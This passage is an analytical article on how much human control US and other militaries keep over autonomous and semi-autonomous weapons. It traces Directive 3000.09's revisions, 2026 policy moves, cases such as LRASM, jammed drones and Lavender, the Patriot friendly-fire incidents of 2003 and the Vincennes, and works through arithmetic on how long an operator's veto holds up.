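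The misunderstanding probably persists because it works fairly well as practical advice. An engineer who builds a weapon with a human in the loop avoids the senior review, while one who leaves the human out usually needs approval from three very senior officials, twice. The paperwork involved can make the rule feel like a prohibition to someone running a weapons programme.

One strict rule in the 2012 edition barred a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform from selecting and engaging new targets by itself if it lost contact with its operator. The rule applied only to semi-autonomous weapons, so it did not stop anyone from proposing an autonomous weapon and seeking approval for it.

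### What changed in 2023

The Department of Defense reissued its 2012 directive, *DoDD 3000.09*, on 25 January 2023, citing changes in the department and the world over the previous decade and its requirement to renew directives periodically. Michael Horowitz, who had written about the loop categories with Paul Scharre, was by then a Pentagon official working on the revision. He told the trade publication Breaking Defense that the directive's "fundamental approach" remained sound. A May 2017 amendment had left the sentence on human judgment unchanged, and in 2023 the department replaced only "shall" with "will" in that sentence.

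The 2023 edition of the US policy on autonomy in weapons systems changed the term "human-supervised" to "operator-supervised" but left the human's role the same. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) found that the new edition had similar shortcomings to the old one.

The more important changes were to the exemptions from senior review. In 2012, supervised weapons were exempt if they defended the base where they stood or the vehicle or ship that carried them. The US Department of Defense extended this exemption to "networked defense", in which the weapon may be away from what it defends. It also added an exemption for supervised weapons that defend deployed drones and other uncrewed vehicles. This new exemption is not limited to defense against urgent or overwhelming attacks, unlike the one for crewed bases and ships. Under both, the weapon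 may select only equipment as targets. More weapons with a human on the loop can therefore be fielded through ordinary approval.

Under the 2012 edition, designers of semi-autonomous drones could not build them to select new targets after losing contact with their operators. The 2023 edition dropped this rule. The effect may be smaller than it seems, because a drone designed to select new targets once an enemy jams the link has an autonomous mode, and so normally needs senior approval. But designers can now ask for permission to build in behaviour that was previously prohibited.

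Several other changes made the policy stricter. The 2012 edition required a weapon to finish its engagements within the intended time, and the new one added the intended geographic area. The officials must now verify that the design and planned use account for risks to people and objects that are not targets. A substantial change to an approved weapon's algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets requires a new review. Weapons that use AI must follow the Pentagon's AI principles, which say people need to be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) also reported a new working group to help the senior officials with their reviews.

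The waiver for urgent need became broader. It now expressly covers the requirement for senior approval, and it no longer excludes the legal review on the officials' checklist. A separate paragraph still requires the military services to review the legality of any weapon they acquire, so a waiver would not remove that duty.

### American usage in 2026

In its February 2026 dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic declined to allow its products to be used for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of US citizens, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026). On 27 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to designate the company a "supply chain risk". He then quickly reached a deal with its competitor OpenAI, which accepted "any lawful use" of its products.

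Accounts of Anthropic's position differ on where the boundary lies. According to Human Rights Watch, the company drew its line at weapons that select and engage targets with no human involvement, which might permit a gun whose operator can stop it. Bloomberg reported that Anthropic also insisted that humans make the final decision to use force. In the ordinary sense of those words, this would rule out the same gun, since it fires unless somebody objects. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited the unreliability of current technology as a reason for the refusal, so the company's objection to fully autonomous weapons may not be permanent.

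Human Rights Watch also wrote that a January Pentagon memo on AI "apparently removed" the requirement for appropriate human judgment. The "apparently" was warranted, because Bloomberg still described the requirement as current policy in June and the directive had not changed.

In April the Pentagon approved a revised targeting doctrine, which sets out how American forces choose what to attack. It did not publish the document, but Bloomberg reviewed it and described it in a June article carried by NDTV. A new chapter on the future describes current practice as "'human in the loop' systems, in which a human initiates actions". It predicts a move to systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and adds that the speed of warfare and adversaries' progress in AI may require "completely autonomous systems".

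The doctrine's version of "in the loop" differs importantly from the usual one. If software proposes a target and an officer approves it, the officer is in the loop by Human Rights Watch's definition, because the weapon cannot fire without a human command. It is harder to say who "initiates" the attack. Like the Air Force's 2009 forecast, the phrase "human monitoring" does not establish that the person monitoring can stop the attack. The doctrine did warn against relying too heavily on AI "without human oversight", and it held commanders responsible for complying with the law of war whatever tools they used.

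A Pentagon official replied to Bloomberg that the department "ensures that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that its AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". The statement is compatible with the doctrine, because it describes the present while the doctrine describes a possible future. However, the official did not explain which decisions are critical, and a commander's decision to activate a weapon might be one of them even if nobody approves the individual targets. The second claim covers only AI, whereas the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon does not depend on AI. Phalanx can therefore select and engage targets by itself without contradicting the official, if its decades-old automation does not count as AI.

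In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered an update to Directive 3000.09 by 3 September. The update is supposed to ensure that the military adopts AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". The memorandum contains no instruction to keep or drop the requirement for human judgment, but it requires AI systems to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". A weapon with a person on the loop would meet that definition, and so might a weapon that someone could correct only after it had fired.

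On 12 June Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Hegseth about the risks to American and allied forces from a rapid rewrite. He asked how the Pentagon would reduce those risks if it shortened testing, fielded weapons faster or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) argues for broader definitions that would count the software in the kill chain as a weapon system in its own right. This software combines sensor data, selects targets and determines when to strike. Under those definitions, the Pentagon would have to assess the human's role in the targeting software as well as at the launcher.

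The update was still pending on 24 July, according to Just Security, and no new edition appears to have been published by early December, three months after the deadline. Meanwhile, the Pentagon has begun to organise for wider use of these weapons. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported on 2 December that a new command for drones and other uncrewed systems should begin initial operations by 1 October 2027. Her article does not mention a revised directive, but this is weak evidence that none exists, because the Pentagon kept its April targeting doctrine from the public and could have done the same with a new policy on autonomy.

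### Britain reconsiders

British defence officials were also thinking about lifting the requirement that humans always choose targets, according to Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times report. One official told the newspaper that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop". Other NATO countries were debating similar changes.

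The official used "in the loop" in its strict sense, in which a person selects or approves the target. If Britain dropped that requirement, it could still require someone on the loop who could stop the weapon. Such a policy might fit the Ministry of Defence's ambiguous statement of 2011. The summary does not specify whether the officials wanted to keep the power to stop the weapon, and it reports only that the government was discussing the matter and had not yet decided.

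## Human in the loop and the semi-autonomous weapon

A weapon has a human in the loop if it engages only targets that a person has selected or approved. Selecting and approving are different jobs. A pilot selects a target by spotting a truck, deciding that it is carrying ammunition and firing a missile at it. An analyst approves a target by looking at a truck that software has already marked as hostile and clicking to confirm.

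The reason for the attack comes from the pilot. He has looked at other vehicles and left them alone, and he uses what he knows about the road and the enemy unit to make his choice. The analyst checks a choice that software has already made. She can reject a bad proposal, but she may never see the vehicles that the software ignored.

The two attacks can also go wrong at different points. If the pilot has identified the truck correctly, his missile may still hit something else. The analyst's strike will probably hit the truck on her screen, but it may be a civilian truck delivering bread. An attack can carry both risks, for example if the analyst approves a proposed target and a crew then fires a homing missile at it from long range.

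The US Department of Defense treats both jobs as selection by an operator, so a weapon can be semi-autonomous with the operator in either job. The term "semi-autonomous" is slightly narrower than "human in the loop", because Directive 3000.09 does not apply to munitions that an operator guides manually. A soldier who steers a wire-guided missile to a tank is in the loop, but the directive does not classify the missile.

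### Fire and forget

A fire-and-forget missile guides itself after launch. Some lock on before launch, when the seeker (the sensor in the nose) can already detect the target. Others fly towards the target's expected position and switch on the seeker when they get close, so nobody can confirm at launch that the seeker will find the right object.

The directive still counts lock-on-after-launch missiles as semi-autonomous, but only if crews rely on tactics and procedures that "maximize the probability" that the only targets in the seeker's "acquisition basket" when the seeker switches on are the ones an operator selected. The basket is the region the seeker can search at that moment. Crews can keep other objects out of it by using a recent sighting, firing from closer range or waiting until nearby traffic has cleared. Air-to-air missiles such as AMRAAM, which turn on their own radar late in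 flight, depend on similar precautions.

The missile's status therefore depends partly on how people use it. A crew that fires at a lone frigate in an empty sea easily meets the condition. If the same crew fires the same missile into a busy strait on an hour-old report, it is hard to argue that they have maximised the probability that the basket holds only the selected target. The directive also sets no minimum for that probability, so the best tactics available could satisfy the wording whether they achieve 95 per cent or 60 per cent.

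### One ship in a formation

The Long Range Anti-Ship Missile (LRASM), which Lockheed Martin builds for the US Navy and Air Force, is harder to classify. Suppose a patrol aircraft sights five warships and a bomber crew picks the destroyer in the middle. The crew loads the group's position and a description of the destroyer into the missile, then launches it from 370 kilometres away.

At about 280 metres a second, the missile takes 22 minutes to arrive. A ship travelling at 30 knots can cover about 20 kilometres in that time, so without fresh information, the destroyer could be anywhere in a circle of about 1,300 square kilometres. The missile can receive updates by data link, but its designers expected an enemy to jam the link and built the missile to continue without it. As it approaches, it detects the ships' radars, then uses an infrared sensor to compare the ships with its stored description,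 and dives at the one that matches.

The fire-and-forget clause does not fit this attack well, because five ships are in the basket and the crew selected only one. The clause would fit if the crew had selected all five as a group, provided that no tanker had strayed among them. A crew that wants to hit a particular ship therefore has a weaker claim under the clause than a crew that would accept any of the five. To call the attack on the destroyer semi-autonomous, the Pentagon has to rely on its general definition, which lets software identify potential targets once an operator has selected the one to attack.

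Mark Gubrud, the physicist who criticised the directive in 2012, objects that this treatment lets target selection by a machine pass as semi-autonomous. He argues that if several ships are in view and the missile has to work out which one to hit, it is selecting a target, whichever ship the crew intended at launch. The wording of the 2023 edition gives his argument some support. The 2012 edition defined target selection as the "determination" that a target is to be engaged, but the new one defines it as the "identification" of a target for engagement, and LRASM identifies a ship before engaging it.

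The usual reply is that the operator has already identified the ship or group, and the missile only has to find it again. Paul Scharre takes roughly this view of LRASM in his 2018 book *Army of None*. On this view, recognising the ship the crew picked is different from deciding that a ship is worth attacking. The New York Times reported in 2014 that a test missile launched from a bomber off California had cut contact with its operators halfway and then "decided" which of three ships to attack. If the crew had specified which ship to look for, the word means only that the missile recognised that ship.

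The reply works when the stored description fits only one ship. If the formation contains two destroyers of the same class, the crew may have meant the one in the middle, but once the ships have changed places, the missile cannot reliably tell them apart and will attack whichever better matches the description. The Pentagon would still call the missile semi-autonomous, because the definition covers what a weapon "is intended" to engage, and would treat a hit on the other destroyer as an unintended engagement. Gubrud's objection is strongest in this case, because the missile can act only on a description of the type of ship, even though a person chose a particular one.

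The semi-autonomous label can exempt the missile from the senior review. The directive requires the department to document why a weapon qualifies for the exemption, before formal development and again before fielding. A working group will advise on doubtful cases when a military service asks. The people who want the missile can therefore settle its category without the three senior officials who would otherwise have to approve the missile.

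### How specific is a "specific target group"?

The directive defines a specific target group as a "discrete group of potential targets", so an operator may select the eight tanks on a particular ridge but not tanks in general.

The distinction becomes much less clear once the targets move. Just Security describes a brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation sighted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The directive's wording leaves it uncertain whether the drones may then hunt for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, even within the area the brigade assigned to them.

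They probably should not, at least as semi-autonomous weapons. A tank driving cross-country at 40 kilometres an hour covers about 13 kilometres in 20 minutes, so the eight tanks could be anywhere in some 550 square kilometres, where other units may have tanks of the same model. Unless the drones can tell one unit's tanks from another's, an order to attack the tanks from the ridge is in practice an order to attack any tank of that model within 13 kilometres. Such an order specifies only a type of target and a search area, so the drones are hard to distinguish from weapons that search an area for targets on their own.

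Just Security has called on the Pentagon to spell out cases like this one. A limit on how old the sighting can be would probably help more than more examples of formations, because an operator's selection of eight tanks may be specific when she makes it but too vague to act on 15 minutes later.

### Approval in name only

A weapon counts as human-in-the-loop if a person approves the targets that the machine proposes, even if that person clicks "yes" to everything. The classification requires only that someone approve the target, whether or not that person could have made a different decision.

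The reviewer's approval counts as a decision only if she has some information independent of the machine's. If software marks a truck as a rocket launcher and she sees only a blurred image with the words "rocket launcher, 91%", she can confirm little except that there is a truck. A second sensor, a report from troops nearby or a list of known civilian vehicles would give her a basis for disagreeing, provided she has time to consult it.

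An analyst who reviews targets needs the authority to reject them, and she has to be able to use it in practice. She may have a "reject" button but also a commander who demands an explanation every time she presses it, or the same target may come back to her an hour after she rejects it. Even without such pressure, people tend to defer to automated advice, a tendency psychologists call automation bias.

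The American directive requires interfaces that trained operators can readily understand, feedback on the system's status, and data sources that the relevant personnel can audit. It does not set a minimum review time or require a second source of information.

Ukraine is the best-known current example of the strain on reviewers. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine*, an opinion article, asks when human validation becomes "a fiction", given that the Avengers platform can flag up to 12,000 enemy assets a week, or one every 50 seconds. That figure alone does not prove that review has failed, because the load on each reviewer depends on how many people share the work. If a careful check takes five minutes, 12,000 checks take 1,000 hours, which 25 analysts could manage in a 40-hour week. Ukraine also lacks the munitions to strike everything that Avengers finds, so many of the flagged assets will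 never need approval for a strike.

The article's warning about exhausted analysts is plausible, but the article gives no review times or rejection rates for Ukraine. It proposes treating approval rates near 100 per cent under heavy load as a warning sign and auditing how often people overrule the software. A high approval rate is ambiguous by itself, because a perfect reviewer will approve 98 per cent of proposals if 98 per cent are correct. Commanders would learn more by slipping known errors into the queue and counting how many the reviewers catch.

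An interviewee in GZERO Media's *In Ukraine's AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots* describes cases in which human reviewers caught recognition software classifying a Ukrainian soldier as Russian. Nobody died, and the people who saw the mistake concluded that they could not delegate such decisions to a machine. The interviewee presents human confirmation as a safety measure as much as an ethical one. This is one person's account, but soldiers have an obvious interest in a check that might keep a drone from attacking them.

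Speed is a harder problem than volume, because extra staff do not help when each decision has to take less than a second. Ukraine's Octopus interceptor drone is designed to destroy incoming Russian drones without anyone approving each interception, because nobody would have time to consider each one. The Cipher Brief argues that in a mass attack, waiting for approvals could lead to more civilian and military deaths than it prevented.

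In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call that human reviews of targets in Gaza could be very short. He interviewed six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, who described Lavender, a system that marked people as suspected militants. One officer said that he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike and added nothing as a human but "a stamp of approval". According to the investigation, the main check was that the target was a man, and the army knew that about 10 per cent of Lavender's identifications were wrong.

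If those figures are right, a batch of 1,000 names would contain about 100 errors. Checking that each person is a man would remove only the women wrongly included. It would not remove a man with the wrong name or an innocent reason for his phone calls.

The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants, described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently. Officers could have ignored this rule, so the denial does not fully answer the claim of 20-second reviews. But that claim rests on anonymous testimony, and the military has not released logs that would show how long reviews took. The bombs were ordinary weapons launched by people, so even the worst version of the account describes a human in the loop.

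The pace of a campaign is weaker evidence of how people review targets than testimony about those reviews. *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*, published by Homeland Security News Wire, repeats US Central Command's claim that American forces, with help from AI, struck more than 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours of their 2026 operation. That is an average of one target every 86 seconds or less, but planners can vet targets for months before a war begins, and many people can vet them at once.

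Until September 2026, the UN draft text on autonomous weapons would have required a person to check certain AI-identified targets before a strike. American and Russian diplomats then removed the requirement, according to Fakti.bg's *US, Russia soften global rules on AI weapons*, which relays a Washington Post report. This leaves countries largely free to decide whether to require such a check, within the general duties that humanitarian law imposes on attackers.

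### When the link fails

Small attack drones often lose contact with their pilots near the target, where hills block the radio signal or the enemy jams it. Terminal guidance software steers the drone through this last part of its flight. Stepanenko (2025) wrote in *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* that Russia and Ukraine were both developing AI drones, partly to get around jamming. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes AI in Ukrainian systems as improving particular functions, such as navigation or targeting, without making the whole system autonomous.

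Suppose a pilot sees a military truck through the drone's camera and marks it on the screen. The software stores the truck's appearance, looks for the truck in each new frame and steers to keep it in the centre. When the drone is 500 metres from the truck, jamming cuts the link. The drone flies on at 25 metres a second and hits the truck 20 seconds later.

The human was in the loop, because the pilot selected the truck that the drone attacked. The pilot could not stop the drone during those 20 seconds, but the category has never required the ability to stop an attack. Even the stricter 2012 Department of Defense rule on lost links would have allowed the attack, because the pilot had already selected the truck. Earlier versions of the American Switchblade 600 worked in much the same way, according to Just Security. An operator flew the drone for most of the mission, and it could pursue a selected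 target through the final dive without a data link.

Small changes in the facts alter the answer.

| What the pilot did before the link failed | What the software did next | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Marked one truck | Followed that truck and hit it | In the loop |
| Marked one truck | Lost it behind trees and broke off the attack | In the loop |
| Marked one truck | Lost it and attacked another that looked similar | Out of the loop for the truck it hit, if the designers meant it to switch |
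| Marked a row of parked aircraft | Picked one aircraft from the row | In the loop, if the row is a "specific target group" |
| Sent the drone to a location | Picked an object there | Out of the loop |

The third row is the easiest to overlook. Tracking software often loses its target for a moment, behind smoke or a tree, and has to find it again. If it accepts only a close match near where the truck disappeared, it is probably still following the pilot's choice, but if it accepts any truck in view, the pilot no longer determines what the drone attacks. Engineers set that tolerance when they write the software, and the pilot may not know what it is. If the tracker simply mistakes one truck for another, that error does not make the drone an autonomous weapon under the directive.

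Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's drone attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, seems to belong in the fourth row. Just Security reports that operators manually selected the final target groups on their screens, and that the drones could keep adjusting their course after losing the signal and could identify and prioritise targets with onboard vision. This arrangement suits parked aircraft much better than tanks, because parked aircraft usually don't move before the drone arrives.

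Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* relays an account in which software chose the target of the Russian drone that struck the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. If that account is right, the drone probably belongs in the last row. Homeland Security News Wire adds that the wreckage apparently had no antenna for contact with an operator, which led Ukrainian air defence commanders to conclude that the drone was fully autonomous. Without an antenna, nobody could have chosen or approved a target in flight, but someone could have chosen it before launch by loading a picture of the propane tanks along with the route.

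The same article reports a claim by Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, that ten drones lost their communications link and then used onboard AI to find and attack Russian soldiers. If he is right, these drones had no human in the loop, although they had lost their link just as the drone in the truck attack had. Kokhanovskyy has a product to promote. To check his claim, an investigator would need video from before the link failed, to see whether a pilot had already marked the soldiers the drones attacked.

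## Human on the loop and the power to stop a weapon

The drones that Kokhanovskyy described selected their own targets, and nobody could call them off. If a person had been watching with the power to stop them, that person would have been on the loop. That power can be either a veto or a halt.

A veto cancels one engagement before it happens, while a halt switches the weapon off after it has made a mistake. Suppose a ship's gun marks an approaching friendly helicopter as a target. A sailor who recognises the helicopter in time can veto the engagement by pressing the stop button before the gun fires. If he realises the mistake only when the gun hits the helicopter, he can press the same button to protect the next one. A halt is easier because he only has to notice that something has gone wrong, rather than judge a particular target correctly in the seconds before the shot, but it comes too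 late to protect the people in the first helicopter.

The usual definitions do not distinguish between these powers. Scharre and Horowitz's definition, as reported by Popular Science, requires only that a person can stop future firing, so a halt is enough. The US Department of Defense says that operators must be able to end engagements "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". A halt meets that test if the damage from the first mistakes is acceptable, but if one wrong shot could bring down an airliner, only a veto meets it. The wording also concerns what the weapon is designed to allow, so a gun with a stop button may qualify even if its operators rarely manage to press it in time.

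### The automatic modes of Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot

Phalanx has the simplest arrangement. In automatic mode it needs no approval to fire and can reportedly track six targets at once, according to Watts's *Written Evidence (AIW0014)* to a British parliamentary committee. The crew can press an abort button or switch the gun off. The Strategist's *Regulating autonomous weapons* (2017) calls this an option to exercise control but not a guarantee, because the people at the console may be distracted, overwhelmed with data or dead. Even an alert crew has little time, because the gun is effective to about 1.5 kilometres and a missile flying at 300 metres a second covers that distance in five seconds.

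Aegis, the radar and missile system on larger American warships, gives its crew more choices, which Scharre describes in *Army of None*. In manual mode, people direct each engagement. Two intermediate modes, Semi-Auto and Auto SM, automate more of the work, but a person must still act before a missile leaves the ship, so the human is in the loop despite the word "auto". Auto-Special is the only mode in which Aegis fires at whatever meets its criteria unless somebody stops it. The crew sets those criteria beforehand. For example, it can let Aegis respond automatically to fast missiles just above the waves and still require a person's approval to fire at an aircraft.

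Patriot, the US Army's ground-based system against aircraft and missiles, has two modes. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), a personal history by John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who began working on the system in the late 1970s, explains how they differ. In semi-automatic mode, a battery holds fire until an operator authorises the engagement, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. The operator can also veto an engagement after launch by aborting the missile in flight. Only semi-automatic mode requires a person to press "Confirm" before Patriot engages, although The Strategist says this of the system in general.

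Patriot's automatic mode gives an operator few chances to influence what the computer does next. One of the contractor's engineers told Hawley that the mode's logic came from Safeguard, a system that the United States deployed briefly in the 1970s to destroy nuclear warheads at the edge of space, where hardly anything friendly flies. Patriot works much lower, among airliners and friendly jets, and its algorithms handled ambiguous objects badly. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it advised operators not to use automatic mode.

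Intercepting a ballistic missile is too fast and complicated for a person to take part in each step, so crews switched Patriot to automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991. The Army was very pleased with the results and kept relying on that mode after the war.

### Why the Pentagon is lenient about local defence

Directive 3000.09 does not require senior review of supervised weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles. It does not explain this exemption, but the conditions it sets suggest some reasons.

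Requiring a human to approve each shot may be worse than having one supervise the weapon with the power to stop it. A crew facing 20 missiles cannot approve each shot with due care and still shoot them all down. Hawley, who is not an enthusiast for automation, thinks such an attack clearly requires near-autonomous operation. He also warns against operators who trust the machine too little and supervise it "too closely" to let it work.

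The targets are also easier to describe than most, and the surroundings are more orderly. Human Rights Watch left such defences out of its proposed ban for this reason. A weapon tied to one ship or base can do harm only within range of it. Commanders need senior approval to use an exempted weapon in another role.

The rule that these weapons may select only equipment as targets limits what their users intend to attack, but it doesn't protect the crew of a jet that the computer mistakes for a missile. The 2023 exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles is also harder to justify on these grounds, because it covers attacks that are neither urgent nor overwhelming. The analyst Zachary Kallenborn told Breaking Defense that the change had made it easier to develop an armed robot dog.

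### When the veto runs out

Suppose a weapon declares a new target every 4 seconds and fires at each one 8 seconds after declaring it. The operator checks the targets in order, taking 6 seconds for each.

| Target | Weapon declares it | Operator finishes checking | Weapon fires | Can she veto? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 s | 6 s | 8 s | Yes |
| 2 | 4 s | 12 s | 12 s | Only just |
| 3 | 8 s | 18 s | 16 s | No |
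| 4 | 12 s | 24 s | 20 s | No |

Each check takes less time than the weapon allows, so a test with one target would show that the veto works. It fails from the third target on because work arrives faster than the operator can do it. If s is the time she needs for each check, d the interval between declarations and D the delay before firing, she finishes target n at ns, and the weapon fires at it at (n − 1)d + D. When s is greater than d, her veto lasts as long as

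n ≤ (D − d)/(s − d)

With these numbers, the result is (8 − 4)/(6 − 4), or two targets. Lengthening the delay from 8 to 20 seconds raises the number to eight. But a missile travelling at 300 metres a second comes 3.6 kilometres closer in the extra 12 seconds, and the operator still falls behind in a longer attack.

A second operator helps more. If two people take alternate targets, each gets a new one every 8 seconds and needs only 6 to check it, so neither falls behind. A single operator can also keep up by skipping every third target, but the weapon would then fire a third of its shots without a check. In practice, check times would vary, and doubtful targets, for which a veto matters most, would take longest.

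A halt can still be useful after the veto has failed. Suppose that 16 seconds into the attack, the weapon wrongly fires at target 3. It fires again at 20, 24 and 28 seconds before the operator notices the error and presses the button at 31 seconds, a second before the next shot. If the weapon had declared 20 targets and the same fault affected every one from the third on, the halt would come too late for four wrong shots but prevent the other 14.

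The number of extra shots is roughly the time she takes to notice divided by the interval between shots. In those 15 seconds, a weapon that fires every second would fire about 15 more wrong shots, while one that fires once a minute would fire none. Halting the weapon also stops its correct shots, so an operator who has seen one mistake while real missiles are approaching may reasonably hesitate to switch off the ship's defences.

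### One person supervising many weapons

Robotics researchers estimate how many machines one person can run with a measure called fan-out:

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time

Neglect time is how long a machine can work acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long a person must spend on it before leaving it again. A drone that can search unattended for 50 seconds and then needs 10 seconds of attention has a fan-out of (50 + 10)/10, or six, because the operator can attend to five others while it searches.

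Human Rights Watch's question about the 2012 directive was whether one operator could manage a dozen on-the-loop weapons. By this measure, if each weapon needs 10 seconds of attention at a time, each must be safe to ignore for 110 seconds. If the operator is supposed to have a veto, "safe to ignore" has to mean that the weapon will not fire at anything nobody has checked. The weapon in the timing example creates 6 seconds of work every 4 seconds, so it needs more than one supervisor to itself.

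Fan-out is an upper limit because it assumes that the drones need attention at different times, while an attack tends to make them all need it at once. If six drones each find a target at the same moment and will fire in 20 seconds, an operator who needs 10 seconds to check each target can check only two. Just Security reports that Anduril advertises teams of drones under a single operator. That operator's ability to veto strikes depends mostly on how many drones are likely to find targets at the same time, and less on how many she can direct when little is happening.

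### The Patriot incidents of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three aircrew. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, still judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. The batteries had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, eight successfully and the ninth probably so. But Hawley (2007) calculated in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* that two of the 11 engagements by American units, or 18 per cent, were against friendly aircraft.

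The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait in March. Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, so the crew believed it was heading for them. Their orders allowed them to fire at such a missile in self-defence. The Tornado did not respond to the coded radio signal used to identify friendly aircraft. British investigators later found that the crew had about a minute to decide, and that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

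This incident does not clearly fit one category. The Defense Science Board described the batteries' operating protocol as "largely automatic", but according to the British account, the crew decided to launch. If they did, the human was in the loop, and the crew's mistake was to trust the computer's classification rather than to miss a chance to veto the launch.

Automation played a more direct part in the loss of a US Navy F/A-18 in April. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders had told batteries to keep their launchers on standby. The computer could stay in automatic mode, but nothing would fire until someone returned a launcher to ready, which gave people time to check again. Then a battery reported a ballistic missile. The tactical director, an officer at battalion headquarters, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, he only wanted to prepare. He either did not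 know or did not remember that the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, and the first available launcher fired.

There was no ballistic missile. Hawley's 2017 account attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference between radars. The interceptor flew to where the missile should have been, switched on its own seeker and found the F/A-18. Hawley doubts that the launch crew ever knew for certain that they had engaged an aircraft. His 2007 report instead describes a jet that the computer misclassified as a missile. The difference matters for supervision because an operator might in principle have noticed that a track was moving like a jet, but she could not have learned from a false track that the interceptor would find an F/A-18.

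The commanders had improvised something close to a human in the loop, since nothing could fire until a person acted. But that person did not realise that his order amounted to approval. The Pentagon's current directive requires an interface that makes clear which actions the operator must perform and which the system will, and this case is a good argument for that rule. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the director because he had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thought the recommendation was unfair and attributed it to hindsight.

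A Patriot crew also has little to check the computer against. The control station shows the computer's conclusions as icons on a screen, according to MIT Technology Review, so an operator looking for a mistake mostly sees the same mistaken conclusion. Other radars and headquarters might have supplied a different view, but the connections to them were weak, and the Defense Science Board wrote that a battery could be "very much alone".

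Hawley reports a culture of "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question", although operational tests had shown that the computer sometimes misclassified aircraft. The crews' trust was understandable, because the computer was nearly always right. The coalition flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each ballistic missile that Patriot engaged. If the computer mistook one friendly flight in 20,000 for a missile, it would do very well in a test, but over 41,000 flights it would produce about two false alarms alongside the nine real missiles. An operator could be right to trust the computer about aircraft in general and still face an 18 per cent chance of error each time it identified a missile.

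The crews also had a reason to accept false alarms. Slides from a course on MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) give one type of Iraqi missile a total flight time of three to four minutes. They estimate that failing to launch could kill thousands of people, and shooting down a friendly aircraft fewer than ten. As a crude calculation, if the first mistake kills 1,000 people and the second kills two, firing saves lives on average when the chance that the target is a real missile exceeds 2 in 1,002, or about 0.2 per cent. This supports firing when the only alternative is to do nothing, but the argument is much weaker if the crew can use another 30 seconds to check.

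In a third incident, nobody at the battery stopped the engagement. The pilot of an American F-16 south of Najaf detected the battery's radar preparing to guide a missile at him and destroyed it with a missile, without injuring anyone. In the Los Angeles Times article *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*, Philip Coyle, a former Pentagon official, said the pilot had done the right thing and named the automated engagement mode as a possible cause.

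Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reported that an Army briefing that year recommended operating Patriot manually rather than on automatic. The briefing added that "every effort must be made to avoid autonomous fire units". This was probably a warning about isolated units rather than autonomous weapons, because in air defence an autonomous unit is normally one that has lost contact with its headquarters.

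After the F/A-18 was shot down, the Air Force barred the batteries from firing, even in self-defence, without approval from its own controllers. That put a human in the loop. Hawley says it also took Patriot out of the fight, because a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can get approval. No more ballistic missiles came, so the rule was never tested against one. The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control over major actions, with new software, displays and training to support this. The Army changed its procedures and taught crews to question the computer, but by Hawley's account similar errors still occurred in tests of upgraded software when events did not follow the script.

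### The Vincennes and human judgment

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport shared by airliners and military aircraft. The crew mistook the Airbus for an Iranian F-14 fighter. Several believed it was descending towards the ship, although the ship's Aegis system correctly recorded that it was climbing. The aircraft did not answer radio warnings. Captain Will Rogers authorised the firing of two missiles, which killed all 290 people on board.

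The Vincennes disaster often comes up in arguments about autonomous weapons because the ship carried Aegis, one of the most automated weapon systems of its day. Aegis was not in its automatic mode, and Rogers had to authorise the shot, so a human was in the loop. He authorised it about seven minutes after the airliner took off and a little under four minutes after he first heard of a possible threat, which is far more time than Phalanx allows.

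The machine had the right data in this case, and people under fire misread it. The case therefore undermines the hope that moving a person from on the loop to in the loop will solve the problem, but it does not show that supervision from on the loop fails. Whether Auto-Special would have fired on the airliner depends on the criteria the crew had set. It would not have fired on a climbing Airbus if the criteria described only a low, fast missile, but it might have killed the same passengers sooner if the criteria covered any unidentified aircraft approaching the ship.

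### The argument that "on" collapses into "out"

Some critics regard human supervision of a fast weapon as no control at all. Their argument runs as follows.

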